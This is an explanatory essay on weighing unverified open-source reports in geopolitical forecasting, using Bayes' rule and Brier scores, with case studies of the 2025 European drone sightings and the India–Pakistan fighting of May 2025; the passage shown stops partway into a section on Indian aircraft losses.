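# Weighing Unverified Open-Source Intelligence in Real-Time Geopolitical Forecasting

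## Background: how an unverified report changes a forecast

Geopolitical forecasting means assigning probabilities to political and military events, such as whether one state will strike another within a month or whether a ceasefire will hold until a given date. Intelligence analysts do this for governments, volunteers do it in tournaments, traders do it in betting markets, and AI systems now do it by searching the news. In a crisis, much of their evidence consists of unverified claims, which no evidence independent of the source has yet confirmed or refuted. For example, a clip of an explosion may circulate for hours before anyone works out where it comes from, or a newspaper may quote an unnamed official. Forecasters usually cannot wait for verification, because the event may happen first.

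Much of this material falls under open-source intelligence (OSINT), which is analysis of publicly available sources such as videos, satellite images, flight and ship tracks, and posts. The official American definition, in the CIA's *IC OSINT Strategy Rollout* (2024), adds commercially available data and requires that the product answer a specific intelligence need. The *Berkeley Protocol on Digital Open Source Investigations* (2020), a manual from the UN human rights office (OHCHR) and the University of California, Berkeley, for people who investigate war crimes and human rights violations, defines open source information as whatever any member of the public can lawfully observe, buy or request. Hacked or leaked files technically qualify once someone has posted them, though the law may restrict their use. Information that an investigator gets by writing to another internet user does not qualify.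 An anonymous briefing is therefore an awkward case, because the article about it is public but only the journalist can question the official.

### How investigators check a claim

OHCHR divides verification into analysis of the source, the digital file and the content, and asks investigators to check whether the results agree. For a video from a war zone, most of the practical work is establishing where and when it was filmed and finding the original upload.

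Investigators geolocate a picture by matching its buildings, road layouts or hills with a map or satellite image. They may find the time (chronolocation) by measuring shadows, whose length gives the hour, or by comparing the weather in the picture with the records for that day. They look for the original upload by tracing copies back to the earliest one. OHCHR prefers the term "first copy found online", because an earlier copy may have disappeared or passed through a private messaging group before anyone made it public. The file itself is often of limited help, because platforms re-encode uploads, which can remove the date and position the camera recorded. Missing data is therefore no sign of forgery. Investigators then look for corroboration outside the item, taking care that the second source did not get its information from the first.

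If a clip was already online two years before the alleged attack, it cannot be footage of that attack, but the attack may still have happened without anyone filming it.

Bellingcat, a collective of open-source investigators in the Netherlands, has published a list of seven common errors in such work, which the Kyiv Post restates:

- Losing the original source. An aggregator re-uploads a video without a link, and the copy no longer carries the data on when and where someone recorded it.
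- Bias. An analyst who favours one army may collect every clip of the other side's burning vehicles and pass over the rest.
- Failing to archive. The user or the platform deletes the post, and nobody can examine it again.
- Ignoring context. In April 2024 an Israeli government aircraft flew south towards Sinai, and its track on a flight-tracking site became a rumour that Prime Minister Netanyahu was secretly leaving before an Iranian attack.
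- Overrating a tool. One site took the shadows of clouds on a satellite image for craters from that same attack.
- Overlooking edits. Clips of Ukrainian drone strikes often splice the attacking drone's own view with footage from another one, and a watermark can hide the details that a reverse image search needs.
- Rushing. In November 2022 the Associated Press (AP) blamed Russian missiles for a fatal explosion in Poland on the word of one unnamed official, and withdrew the story a day later, according to The Spokesman-Review's *How an anonymous source raised false alarm of Russian strike on Poland*.

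The plane really flew that route, and the satellite image of the clouds was genuine. Both would have passed checks of place, time and origin, because the mistake was in what people inferred from them.

### Three questions inside one report

A single report usually makes claims about whether an event happened, who did it, and what follows from it, and these claims can differ in quality. An AP alert from 2022 is a clear example. On 15 November, an explosion killed two people in the Polish village of Przewodów. Shortly before 2 p.m., the AP sent an alert in which a "senior U.S. intelligence official" said that Russian missiles had crossed into Poland, a NATO member.

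No one seriously doubted that the explosion happened, but the attribution, meaning the judgement about who was responsible, was wrong. The Spokesman-Review recounts that commentators were already discussing whether NATO members might invoke their mutual-defence pact and retaliate against Russia. They had carried their certainty about the explosion over to who caused it, and then to the consequences. NATO's secretary general then said, the day after the explosion, that a stray Ukrainian air-defence missile had most likely caused it.

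The AP's rules call for a second source when the first is confidential, with exceptions decided case by case. The agency later fired the reporter it held mainly responsible for the error (Bauder, 2022, *AP fires reporter, reviews sourcing rules after Poland missile-strike error*). The practical correction took about a day, but the formal one came ten months later, in September 2023, when Poland's justice minister announced that prosecutors had reached an "unequivocal opinion" that the missile was Ukrainian (The Moscow Times, 2023, *Poland says missile that killed 2 in 2022 was Ukrainian*).

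Attribution can also go wrong more than once. On the night of 9 to 10 September 2025, Russian drones entered Polish airspace, and the roof of a house in the village of Wyryki-Wola was torn open. The owner said a drone had hit it. The government agreed, and a deputy foreign minister showed the UN Security Council a photograph of the house while blaming Russia, according to Brussels Signal's *Poland embarrassed for misleading UN on damage from drone incursion* (2025). On 16 September the newspaper Rzeczpospolita, citing unnamed state security agencies, reported that a malfunctioning missile from a Polish F-16 had hit the house. Meduza's *Malfunctioning missile fired from F-16 fell on Polish house* (2025) repeated the report outside Poland. Prosecutors in Lublin eventually concluded that it was a missile, but an American-made Sidewinder from an F-35, as hromadske's *Poland closes probe into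 F-35 missile that hit house* (2026) reports.

Which of the three questions matters depends on what the forecaster is predicting. Polish leaders called an emergency meeting on the day of the Przewodów explosion, before anyone had established who was responsible, so forecasting that meeting required only knowing that the explosion had happened. Forecasting NATO retaliation also required knowing who was responsible, and probably whether it was deliberate.

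### Bayes' rule for a single report

Bayes' rule is the standard way to work out how far a piece of evidence should move a probability. Jack Zlotnick, a CIA analyst who took part in the agency's research on the method, gives the form that suits this purpose best (Zlotnick, in *Bayes' Theorem for Intelligence Analysis*, writes it as R = PL):

revised odds = prior odds × likelihood ratio

Odds compare the chance that something is true with the chance that it is not, so a probability of 5% is odds of 1 to 19. The prior odds are the odds before considering the new evidence, and they come from the base rate, which is how often such a thing happens in comparable situations. The likelihood ratio is the probability of the report if its content is true, divided by its probability if the content is false. In Zlotnick's example, a foreign army moves troops to a border. If the analyst thinks the move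 is twice as probable if war is imminent as if it is not, the ratio is 2.

Suppose the prior probability of a cross-border strike in a tense week is 5%, and then a report of one appears. If a strike had happened, such a report would appear with probability 0.8. If none had happened, it would still appear with probability 0.1, because people mishear explosions, recycle old footage and invent things. The likelihood ratio is 0.8 / 0.1 = 8. Multiplying the prior odds of 1/19 by 8 gives revised odds of 8/19, so the probability of a strike is now 8/27, or about 30%.

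Many readers find that low for a report that is eight times as likely to appear when it is true, but whole numbers make the result easier to see. In 1,000 such weeks there would be 50 strikes, 40 of which would produce a report. The 950 quiet weeks would produce 95 false reports. Of the 135 reports, 40 would be true, which is again about 30%. Quiet weeks are so much more common that even a 10% rate of false alarms produces more false reports than true ones.

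The forecaster's question, however, is often the consequence. Say that retaliation within a week has a 50% chance after a real strike and a 3% chance otherwise. Then the forecast is

0.30 × 0.50 + 0.70 × 0.03 ≈ 0.17

| How the forecaster treats the report | Probability of a strike | Probability of retaliation |
|---|---|---|
| Takes it at face value | 100% | 50% |
| Weighs it by Bayes' rule | about 30% | about 17% |
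| Ignores it | 5% | about 5% |

The result depends heavily on the probability of a false report, which is usually the hardest number to estimate. If false reports like this one appear in 40% of quiet weeks, as they might when many anonymous accounts are competing for attention, the ratio falls to 2 and the retaliation forecast to about 7%. If they appear in only 2% of quiet weeks, the ratio is 40 and the retaliation forecast is about 35%. The prior also matters. In a week when the two countries are already exchanging fire and the prior is 20%, the original report raises the probability of a strike to 67%.

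The likelihood ratio also depends on which question the report is used to answer. "Russian missiles hit Poland" was strong evidence that something had exploded in Poland, but much weaker evidence about who had fired, because Ukraine's air defence also uses Russian-made missiles, and a Russian barrage that day had made both a stray attacker and a stray interceptor more likely. Suppose the two were equally likely to begin with, and that an official with early information would say "Russian missiles" with probability 0.9 if Russia had fired and 0.6 if a Ukrainian interceptor of the same make had come down. These invented numbers give a ratio of 1.5, which raises the probability of a Russian missile only from 50% to 60%. Zlotnick describes the same effect near the climax of a crisis. After weeks of threats and military alerts, a larger state that only wants to frighten its neighbour is almost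 as likely to move troops towards the border as one that means to invade, so the troop movements hardly change the odds of an invasion.

Zlotnick also warns against counting the same doubt twice when judging whether a report is accurate. An analyst in 1962 who thought the Soviet Union would never be foolish enough to ship missiles to Cuba would therefore disbelieve Cuban refugees who claimed to have seen some. But the analyst's prior already reflects that doubt, and marking down the witnesses for the same reason counts it again. The remedy is to ask how often refugees would tell such stories if there were no missiles, which doesn't depend on Soviet policy. Intelligence services have scales for grading sources that are meant to help with this, and experiments have tested how well people use them.

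Evidence weakens with age, so the forecaster has to revisit old likelihood ratios. For example, a government's assurance in January is a less reliable guide to its policy in February. The forecaster may multiply the odds by a second ratio only if a second report adds information to the first, so outlets that quote the same official count as one report.

The example so far assumes that the report doesn't itself influence events, but reports can. Zlotnick separates evidence that reflects events from evidence that affects them, such as President Kennedy's public warnings against missiles in Cuba. The warnings were meant to lower the odds of missiles, but a mechanical user of Bayes' rule might have raised those odds, reasoning that Kennedy was more likely to warn if missiles were coming. A false report of a strike can make retaliation more likely, because governments may put forces on alert or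 fire back before the correction arrives. The 3% chance of retaliation after no real strike is therefore too low once the false report is circulating. If that chance rises to 10%, the forecast goes from 17% to about 22%. In *Analysing How People Orient to and Spread Rumours in Social Media*, Zubiaga, Liakata and colleagues (2016) describe a false report that affected markets. In 2013 hackers took over the AP's Twitter account and falsely announced that bombs had hit the White House and injured President Obama, and US stock markets fell.

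According to Zlotnick, critics of the method objected that analysts would never agree on exact figures. Bayesians replied that analysts disagree just as much when they use words, but the disagreement is harder to see. That seems right. Writing down 0.8 and 0.1 lets a colleague say which figure is wrong, though it does not make them correct.

### Calibration and the Brier score

Whether a forecaster's numbers are any good can only be judged over many questions. Calibration is the agreement between stated probabilities and frequencies: of the events to which a calibrated forecaster gives 30%, about 30% happen. The usual overall measure is the Brier score, the squared difference between the probability and the outcome (1 if the event happened, 0 if it did not), averaged over the questions. Lower is better. Take ten reported strikes, of which three turn out to be real:

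- A forecaster who says 30% every time scores (3 × 0.7² + 7 × 0.3²) / 10 = 0.21.
- A forecaster who believes every report and says 100% scores (3 × 0² + 7 × 1²) / 10 = 0.70.

The forecaster who says 30% for every report is perfectly calibrated but doesn't distinguish the true reports from the false ones. One who gave 80% to the three real strikes and 10% to the seven others would score 0.019. Glenn Brier, a meteorologist at the US Weather Bureau, introduced the score in *Verification of Forecasts Expressed in Terms of Probability* (1950), where he argued that the most useful forecasts lie near the extremes, provided that the forecaster's skill justifies them. His benchmark was a forecaster who cannot tell one day from another and so gives the average frequency of rain every time. Brier added the errors for "rain" and "no rain", so his scores run from 0 to 2 and are twice those on the scale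 most forecasters use today. In his sample of ten forecasts, the weathermen scored 0.19, against 0.42 for the benchmark.

Brier wanted a scoring rule that gave forecasters no reason to state anything but their real opinion. If an event has true probability p and the forecaster says f, the expected score is p(1 − p) + (f − p)². Lower scores are better, and the forecaster controls only the last term, which is zero when f equals p. In the retaliation example, where p is about 0.17, the expected score is 0.14 for a forecaster who says 17%, 0.15 for one who ignores the report and 0.25 for one who believes it outright. Believing the report therefore adds about eight times as much to the minimum score as ignoring it. If the report had a likelihood ratio of 100, however, the correct forecast would be above 40% and ignoring the report would be the worse mistake. The score doesn't account for consequences,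 so a government that fears a surprise attack may reasonably act on a 17% chance.

### Error rates and what they count

Zlotnick conceded that Bayes' rule prevents only errors in combining evidence, not bad judgements about a single item. He wrote that a practical analyst longs for evidence whose weight is documented, as it is in an insurer's statistics. Error rates from earlier crises could serve this purpose, but they mean little until the analyst knows what was counted.

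Zubiaga and colleagues collected Twitter conversations about nine news events in 2014 and 2015, including the Charlie Hebdo shooting, the Germanwings crash and President Putin's ten-day disappearance from public view. Journalists on the team followed the events and decided afterwards which rumours had proved true. Of 330 conversations, 159 concerned true rumours, 68 concerned false ones, and 103 concerned rumours that remained unresolved. False rumours therefore accounted for about 21% of all the conversations, or 30% of those whose rumours were resolved.

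| Treatment of the 103 unsettled conversations | Share false |
|---|---|
| Count them as not false | 68 of 330, or 21% |
| Leave them out | 68 of 227, or 30% |
| Count them as false | 171 of 330, or 52% |

The same data support all three figures. The last row rests on a mistake that also occurs in research. Some scholars define a rumour as something false, as *Detection and Resolution of Rumours in Social Media* (2017) points out, but most of the literature uses the word for any unverified claim in circulation, which may prove true, false or neither. Leaving out the unsettled cases is more defensible, but it assumes that they resemble the settled ones, and there is some reason to doubt that. Craig Silverman, who founded the rumour-tracking site Emergent, told WNYC Studios that news sites often mention an unverified claim and then do not return to it once someone has resolved it. A tally that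 relies on published corrections will miss those cases.

The measured reliability of rumours also depends on when they are counted. In the Twitter data, the median true rumour took about two hours to resolve and the median false one more than fourteen, so a count on the first evening would catch most of the confirmations, miss many of the refutations, and make the rumours look more reliable than they were. For the same reason, a claim that is still open the next morning deserves somewhat less belief than it did at first, if confirmation would normally have come quickly. These times come from the 129 conversations for which the journalists could identify a deciding tweet, mostly about shootings, a siege and a plane crash in countries with a free press. Claims about a battlefield that no reporter can reach may follow a quite different pattern. Before resolution, users supported true rumours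 only slightly more than false ones, so popular agreement with a claim has a likelihood ratio not far above 1.

Forecasters can also easily put an error rate in the wrong place in Bayes' rule. In the strike example, 95 of 135 reports were false, an error rate of 70%. That rate already reflects how rare strikes are. The likelihood ratio instead uses the probability of a false report in a quiet week, which was 95 in 950, or 10%. A forecaster who hears that "70% of these reports are wrong" and then also applies a low prior discounts the report twice for the rarity of strikes. One who applies a 30% error rate from a week of heavy fighting to a quiet month discounts it too little.

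Finally, someone has to decide what counts as one claim. The 330 Twitter conversations covered only 140 separate stories, so a popular story was counted many times. Reports about the house in Wyryki-Wola raise the same problem. "Russian drones entered Poland" was true, "a Russian drone hit the house" was false, and "a missile from a Polish F-16 hit the house" was right about the missile but wrong about the aircraft. Counting events gives no errors for that night, while counting attributions gives one or two, depending on how the partly correct claim is scored.

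## Drone sightings over Europe, August to November 2025

In the autumn of 2025, people in about a dozen European countries reported drones over airports, air bases and ports, and several governments suspected Russia. On 28 November the Dutch newspaper Trouw published a count of these reports, made with the drone news site Dronewatch. The count is the closest thing to an error rate for the sightings, but the share of Russian drones in it is 7% or 73%, depending on how the reader treats the unresolved incidents.

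### What Trouw counted

Trouw and Dronewatch reviewed about 60 reported incidents in 11 countries, which fall into three groups according to The Moscow Times' *Majority of Reported Drone Incidents in Europe Not Linked to Russia* (2025):

- Four involved Russian drones, in Poland, Romania and Moldova. NATO aircraft had shot them down, or investigators had identified the debris.
- Forty had no visual, radar or debris evidence that a drone had been there.
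- At least 14 had another explanation. Three were hobby or tourist drones, and 11 were not drones at all but such things as aircraft, helicopters, ships and stars.

These groups add up to 58 incidents. *Russia's UAV Campaign Over Europe* (Edwards, Fox O'Loughlin and Bearn, 2026), a study from the International Institute for Strategic Studies (IISS), gives a total of 61, so two or three incidents fall outside these groups.

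Trouw counted reported incidents, so a night when some 20 drones crossed into Poland carries about the same weight as a light over an airfield. The standards of proof were also uneven. An incident counted as Russian only if the drone crashed or a NATO aircraft shot it down, which excludes any surveillance drone that flies home.

| Treatment of the 40 undecided incidents | Share involving Russian drones |
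|---|---|
| Count them as not Russian | 4 of 60, or 7% |
| Leave them out | 4 of 18, or 22% |
| Count them as Russian | 44 of 60, or 73% |

Of the 60 incidents, 14 (23%) had an innocent explanation, and three of those 14 involved real drones. Overall, a drone was present in seven incidents and absent in 11, and in 40 its presence is unknown. Concluding that almost all the sightings were false would mean treating the 40 open incidents as refuted. Concluding that Russia was running a campaign would require many of the 40 to be Russian and part of a common plan, and the count provides no evidence of either.

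The middle figure, 22%, is no safer to use. All four confirmed incidents happened in countries that border Ukraine, where Russian attack drones cross over and crash. The figure combines those crashes with lights mistaken for drones in other countries, so it doesn't accurately describe either group of countries.

Edwards and colleagues object that European radar could not reliably track small, low-flying drones, so most sightings would have gone unconfirmed whether or not they were genuine. Patrick Bolder, a Dutch defence analyst, said in DutchNews.nl's *Dutch military investigates drone sighting over Gilze-Rijen base* (2025) that only a few radar systems in the Netherlands can tell drones from aircraft or birds. The objection is sound for a single sighting, because missing confirmation then has a likelihood ratio close to 1.

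The lack of proof is weak evidence against a few Russian drone flights and stronger evidence against many. Suppose 20 of the incidents away from Ukraine's borders were Russian drones, and each had a one-in-ten chance of leaving proof. The chance that none of them left proof would be 0.9²⁰, or about 12%. For five such drones, it would be 59%. But if the chance of proof was only 2% per flight, even 20 flights would usually leave none.

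Edwards and colleagues say a high rate of false reports is consistent with a Russian plan to create ambiguity. But if false alarms and real drones are equally consistent with that theory, the false alarms are not evidence for it.

### How some sightings ended

Oslo airport closed for about three hours on the night of 22 to 23 September after a report of a possible drone, but police confirmed only that there had been unidentified lights, according to AFP's *Norway police seize foreign-operated drone near Oslo airport*. Police seized a drone near the airport later that week but saw no connection to the closure. Forecasters had to wait more than six weeks for the result of the inquiry. On 6 November, police closed it for lack of evidence that drones had been present, without explaining the lights, according to Reuters' *Norway police end Oslo airport drone probe, citing lack of evidence*.

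Copenhagen Airport closed the same evening for about four hours. The closure affected 20,000 passengers, according to Chatham House's *A 'Drone Wall' is needed for Europe* (2025). Prime Minister Mette Frederiksen called the incidents the most serious hybrid attacks on Danish critical infrastructure to date but did not name a culprit. Nine months later, Copenhagen police said they could neither confirm drone activity nor rule it out, and closed the case without a suspect, according to Jeppesen and Rasmussen's *Danish police find no proof drones caused Copenhagen Airport shutdown* (2026).

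Investigations elsewhere in Denmark had similar results. The broadcaster TV 2 asked all 12 police districts for their findings. Eight had reached a conclusion, and none of those eight could say with certainty that illegal drones had flown, according to B.T.'s *Medie* (2026). One of the eight had checked radar and telephone data, video and witness statements. Police in central and western Jutland received more than 900 reports from the public in nine days and judged that a large part were very probably helicopters, aircraft or satellites, as B.T.'s *Midt- og Vestjyllands Politi har ikke fundet beviser for droner* (2026) reports.

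Denmark's armed forces were more confident that some sightings were of drones. Forsvarskommandoen's *Resume af evaluering af Forsvarets indsats ifm. luftobservationer* (2026), the Danish Defence Command's review of 22 September to 6 October, covers just under 200 reports from military units. Based on soldiers' observations and technical information, the command concluded that there had been drones "in several cases". In one case, observers at an air base used thermal equipment to confirm the presence of drones.

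The review also shows that the data were weak at the time. The command did not have a clear baseline for normal drone activity over its bases. It had sent out extra soldiers to watch for drones, and the number of reports rose in the same period. Until 29 September it titled these reports "drone incident", even when nobody had validated the observation, so a tally of "drone incidents" that a forecaster saw that week could include unvalidated reports.

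At the Borris training area on 28 September, a worker noticed a flying object that a flight-tracking site suggested was an airliner at 2,800 metres. Ten minutes later, several witnesses saw an object over the camp and estimated its height at 150 to 200 metres. Soldiers fired 43 shots at it. The command later found no relevant flight overhead at that moment and thought it improbable that the soldiers had shot at a crewed aircraft, but nobody established what they had shot at.

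The police and the armed forces examined largely different incidents, and the police were looking for evidence of a crime, so their findings do not contradict each other. Neither has determined who was responsible. The chief of defence said the military review had not looked at where the drones came from, according to B.T.'s *Forsvaret konkluderer at der var droner i Danmark* (2026).

Investigators had explained some of the sightings long before the public could use their findings. As early as October 2025, the Danish broadcaster DR reported that investigators had traced several sightings to ordinary aircraft but that the authorities would not give details, according to the trade site DroneXL. Outsiders could then tell that some reports were wrong, but not which ones to discard.

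The European Commission's research centre at Ispra, Italy, recorded dozens of apparent drone flights over its site. Prosecutors found that a mobile-phone signal booster in a nearby home had been setting off the centre's detection system, according to RBC-Ukraine's *Russian drones spotted near EU nuclear facility were just false alarm* (2025), which cites Reuters. A Milan judge had not yet ruled on closing the case. Repeated alarms from one sensor are not independent evidence, because the same fault can cause them all. A forecaster who treated ten of these alarms as independent, each with a likelihood ratio of 2, would have calculated a combined ratio of 1,024.

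### The case for treating the sightings as hostile

Danish officials based their case on the pattern and circumstances of the sightings. Defence Minister Troels Lund Poulsen said that a systematic operation in many places at almost the same time suggested a professional actor. The head of the security service said that the events resembled hybrid warfare elsewhere in Europe and that the risk of Russian sabotage was high. Justice Minister Nicolai Wammen later cited cyberattacks on European airports, airspace restrictions in Poland and an upcoming EU summit in Copenhagen, and said that adversaries do not reveal themselves in hybrid warfare.

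These are good reasons for a government to act on a modest probability, but they are weaker evidence of who flew the drones. After Copenhagen Airport closed, people across Europe were watching for drones, so reports from many places were likely whether or not there was an operation. Tension with Russia raises the prior probability of a Russian drone, but it also raises the probability of a false report, and the two effects partly cancel.

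Many leaders were privately more certain than their evidence justified. When asked whether European countries agreed on who was responsible, the Dutch prime minister, Dick Schoof, said "Yes of course", but added that "we cannot prove it" (York, 2025, *Europe believes Russia behind mysterious drone sightings but 'can't prove it'*).

Edwards and colleagues made the fullest case for Russian involvement in July 2026. They judged it "highly likely" that the Kremlin had run a drone campaign over Europe, and "likely" that Russian-linked ships had launched or recovered some of the drones. Among the 144 reported sightings they collected from August 2024 to February 2026, the monthly average rose from four before September 2025 to 22.5 in the last four months of that year. About 48% of the sightings were over military sites. Their strongest cases fall outside Trouw's period. In January 2025, police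 confirmed up to 20 large drones flying in formation over the Danish port of Køge, which NATO had used to move troops. In February 2026, the Swedish military concluded that a drone jammed near a French aircraft carrier was Russian and came from a Russian spy ship.

The Swedish case makes launches from ships credible, but the 144 sightings add less support than one might expect from so many. Edwards and colleagues removed incidents that someone had assessed as hobby flights or spillover from the war, so the remaining ones are bound to look mysterious, and a rise in reports may reflect a rise in attention. Dronewatch replied that no intercepted signal, wreckage or video ties any drone to any ship, according to The Insider's *IISS report linking Russia’s “shadow fleet” to drones in Europe*. It added that a US fighter jet explained one of the British cases, and that Danish police had found no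 link between the ships they inspected and the sightings. Dronewatch helped to make the Trouw count and is not neutral, but the lack of technical evidence is a matter of record. Edwards and colleagues themselves write that confirming the ship theory will require evidence that is not yet public.

Both camps can feel sure because Russia may well have been behind some of the sightings even though it was probably not behind any particular one. If each of Trouw's 40 undecided incidents had an independent 5% chance of being a Russian drone, the chance that at least one was Russian would be 1 − 0.95⁴⁰, or about 87%. The figure is lower if the incidents are correlated, as they would be if they all depended on whether Russia was sending drones at all. The public evidence seems too weak to call a coordinated campaign "highly likely."

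Such distinctions quickly disappear when others repeat a study's findings. On the day the IISS study appeared, the Institute for the Study of War's *Russian Offensive Campaign Assessment, July 2, 2026* (2026) described the study's 144 reported sightings as 144 incidents of Russian drones.

### Poland, 9 to 10 September

Less than two weeks before the Copenhagen closure, up to 24 Russian drones crossed into Poland overnight. Polish F-16s, Dutch F-35s and an Italian early-warning aircraft responded, NATO aircraft shot down some of the drones, and airports closed. This incursion left a different kind of evidence, wreckage that could be examined within hours, so by morning it was close to certain that Russian drones had entered Poland.

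Intent was harder to judge because a drone bound for Ukraine may drift off course or follow a deliberate route. The cause of the damage in Wyryki-Wola was also harder to judge. EDMO's *False narratives analysis of Russian drone incidents in Romanian airspace* documents claims that Ukraine had staged such incidents.

Physical evidence has remained common along the eastern border. By late July 2026, Romania had counted 33 violations by Russian drones since the start of the full-scale war and had recovered fragments or whole drones from about 50 places, according to OSW's *Ukrainian attacks on Russian logistics hubs* (2026). But some of the drones that have entered NATO states were Ukrainian aircraft that had strayed or that Russian jamming had diverted (Euronews, 2026), so wreckage shows whether a drone was Russian only after someone has identified the model.

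### What a forecaster should have said

One forecasting question was whether NATO members would consult under Article 4 of the alliance's treaty, which a member can request when it feels threatened. Members had done so only a handful of times since 1949, so the base rate for any given week was tiny. On the morning of 10 September, with drones shot down over a member state, a forecast of 90% or more was reasonable. Consultations followed, and by 12 September NATO had announced an operation to strengthen its eastern flank, according to *Drone Incursions in Belgium Spark Probes, NATO-EU Response* (Rostampour, 2025). Estonia's complaint about Russian violations of its airspace that month also led to consultations.

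For Copenhagen, what mattered was whether anyone could prove a Russian role in time. Suppose a forecaster on 23 September gave a 30% chance that Russian drones had closed the airport, and a 10% chance that proof would emerge within a week if they had. Suppose also that consultations had a 70% chance with proof and 5% without. The forecast is then

0.03 × 0.70 + 0.97 × 0.05 ≈ 0.07

With the same assumptions, someone certain that Russia was responsible would put the chance of Denmark requesting consultations at only about 12%. Denmark did not request them, but a forecaster who reasoned that Poland had led to consultations and that Copenhagen looked like the same thing might easily have said 70%.

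The 30% is generous for one night, given that the evidence was lights and eyewitness reports. It should have fallen slowly over the following weeks, because a drone that had left no trace on the first night was unlikely to leave one later. Forecasters should have given a few per cent to Denmark officially blaming Russia by the end of the year, since there was much suspicion but little proof.

Airports close in response to reports, so a false sighting can close one almost as easily as a real drone. Paternoster and Schumann (2025) reviewed more than 24 airports in 12 European countries and found that such disruptions quadrupled between January 2024 and November 2025, with a sudden rise in September. After the Copenhagen closure, a forecaster could have put the probability of another closure somewhere in Europe within a month at about 95% without deciding whether the drones were real. Aalborg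 airport, in northern Denmark, closed two days later.

Some published forecasts did not separate incursions confirmed by debris from unverified drone sightings. After the Danish and Norwegian incidents, *Drones on NATO's Northern Flank*, from the British think tank BISI, called further Russian provocations, including drone incursions, "highly likely" on NATO's eastern and northern borders within three months. Drone debris in a Romanian field would make that forecast correct, regardless of what had flown over Copenhagen. Separate forecasts for the two borders would have let readers check the judgement about the northern one, which was in doubt.

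## Battlefield and hacking claims in the India–Pakistan fighting of May 2025

The claims from the four days of fighting between India and Pakistan in May 2025 are easier to judge than the drone sightings over Europe, most of which were never explained. Many of the most dramatic claims were discredited overnight, but one that India refused to confirm turned out to be at least partly true.

The crisis began on 22 April, when gunmen killed 26 people, most of them tourists, near Pahalgam in Indian-administered Kashmir. India blamed Pakistan, which denied involvement. Early on 7 May, India launched Operation Sindoor, striking nine sites that it called terrorist camps, and Pakistani fighters shot down several Indian aircraft. The two armies shelled each other across the Line of Control, which divides Kashmir, and Pakistan sent drones into India, nearly 400 on the night of 8 May according to Eastern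 Eye. India struck Pakistan's air defences and air bases, and the two sides agreed a ceasefire on 10 May. The Wire's *Pakistan had tactical victory on first night of Op Sindoor* reports that Adrien Fontanellaz, who studied the air war for a Swiss centre for military history, concluded that Pakistan won the first night but that India then gained control over much of Pakistan's airspace.

### A destroyed port, a captured capital and a captured pilot

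On the evening of 8 May, a WhatsApp message claimed that the Indian aircraft carrier INS Vikrant was at Lahore, an inland city. A second version moved the ship to Karachi, Pakistan's main port, and claimed it had destroyed the harbour, according to *Indian News Outlets On Misreporting Spree Over Indo-Pak Conflict* by the Indian fact-checking site BOOM. At about 11 p.m. Indian time, an account on X claimed that the whole port was in ashes. At least 10 Indian news channels reported an attack based on such posts, according to *Missiles and misinformation* (2025) by ISD, a think tank that studies disinformation.

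Zee News, Aaj Tak, India Today and ABP all carried the story of strikes on the Karachi port, some with air-raid sirens in the background. According to Alt News' *The fictional strikes on the Karachi port*, one clip used with the story showed the aftermath of a plane crash in Philadelphia, another image showed a different carrier in a 2023 naval drill, and a third dated from an Israeli air strike on Gaza in 2020.

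The claim that the Indian navy had attacked Karachi lasted about ten hours. That night Sidhant Sibal, an editor at the Indian channel WION, wrote on X that the navy had taken no action there. At 5:25 a.m. a Pakistani journalist filmed himself near the port to show that it was intact. At about 7:40 the port's X account announced heavy damage from an Indian strike, but within minutes the port said that hackers had taken over the account. At 8:40 the Karachi Port Trust announced that the port was working normally.

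The post deserved much less weight than a port official's word by telephone, because hackers can take over an official account, as they had done with the AP's in 2013. For those few minutes, though, it seemed to give the claim the best kind of support, an admission by the victim. BOOM contacted the port's press office and the deputy editor of the Pakistani news site Dawn.com, whose local reporters had found no sign of an attack.

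That same night, Times Now Navbharat claimed that the Indian army was marching into Pakistan (Khandekar, 2025, *How the Indian media's falsehoods impacted lives during its fighting with Pakistan*). CNN News18 reported an attack on Islamabad, and Zee News said Prime Minister Shehbaz Sharif had surrendered. Dawn.com's reporters in the capital had seen nothing of the kind. BOOM published its refutation late on 9 May, about a day after the broadcasts.

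Several outlets also reported a coup in which Pakistan's army chief, Asim Munir, had been arrested. The story began with a single message to an Indian journalist, who posted it on X, and then spread to the major networks, according to Geo News' *Washington Post examines disinformation in Indian media amid war with Pakistan*. A forecaster who saw it on five channels therefore still had only one source. Specific detail did not make a report reliable either. *How the Indian Media Amplified Falsehoods in the Drumbeat of War*, by Das and K.B., lists highly specific but false stories of a strike on a nuclear base and the downing of two Pakistani jets.

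Reports of captured pilots were more plausible, because aircraft had come down. Indian channels reported that one Pakistani pilot was in custody, then two. *Inside the Misinformation and Disinformation War* (Khan, Raj and Khan, 2025) found that Zee News and others illustrated the story with a video from Turkey. Pakistani accounts claimed that Pakistan held an Indian pilot, whom they named. The Indian government's fact-checking unit denied this, according to PIB's *List of Fact Checks since beginning of Operation Sindoor*.

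India's official briefings did not mention a Pakistani prisoner. This omission was evidence against the capture, because a government that holds an enemy pilot usually wants people to know. Suppose there was a 20% chance that India would leave a real prisoner out of its briefings, and that it would certainly not have mentioned one if it had none. The omission then has a likelihood ratio of 0.2, which lowers a 15% belief in the capture to about 3%.

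Corrections were inconsistent. Some outlets retracted the port story and apologised after the Alt News co-founder Mohammed Zubair challenged it, according to Global Voices' *Guns, gags and trolls* (2025). But Reuters Institute's *Truth is the casualty* (2025) describes very few apologies or retractions on television. The Bengali channel ABP Ananda replaced the Philadelphia picture without explanation and left its report of the port's destruction online.

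The slowest correction concerned Mohammad Iqbal, a religious teacher killed by shelling in the Indian district of Poonch on 7 May. News18, Zee News and Republic presented him as a terrorist, a claim the local police soon rejected. Some channels apologised, and on 28 June a court ordered the police to open a case against News18 and Zee News, according to Global Voices' *Fake visuals, defamed civilians, and fabricated wars* (2026).

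Corrections on social media were equally uneven. Khan and colleagues examined 437 misleading posts on X and found that only 73 (17%) carried a Community Note, a correction written by users. ISD found that one post with the Philadelphia footage received a note within 40 minutes, but the original post about the port, which had two million views, never received one. Many users asked Grok, X's chatbot, to check the claims, and it often gave invented or outdated answers.

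None of these sources gives an error rate for wartime claims. Khan and colleagues searched for hashtags that fact-checkers had already linked to falsehoods, so their sample leaves out most of the true reports. PIB's list is also selective, since none of its 47 entries (one of which appears twice) concerns a false report of an Indian victory. Someone who relied on it would have learned that false claims came from Pakistan's side and found nothing about Karachi.

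### The aircraft India lost

Pakistan announced on 7 May that it had shot down five Indian aircraft and taken soldiers prisoner, according to a Bloomberg headline quoted by the partisan Indian weekly Organiser in *Operation Sindoor* (2025). It later raised the number to six, including three French-made Rafales, India's most prized fighters. By May 2026, *Operational Shock* (Niazi, 2026), an article from a Pakistani think tank, put the figure at seven, including four Rafales.

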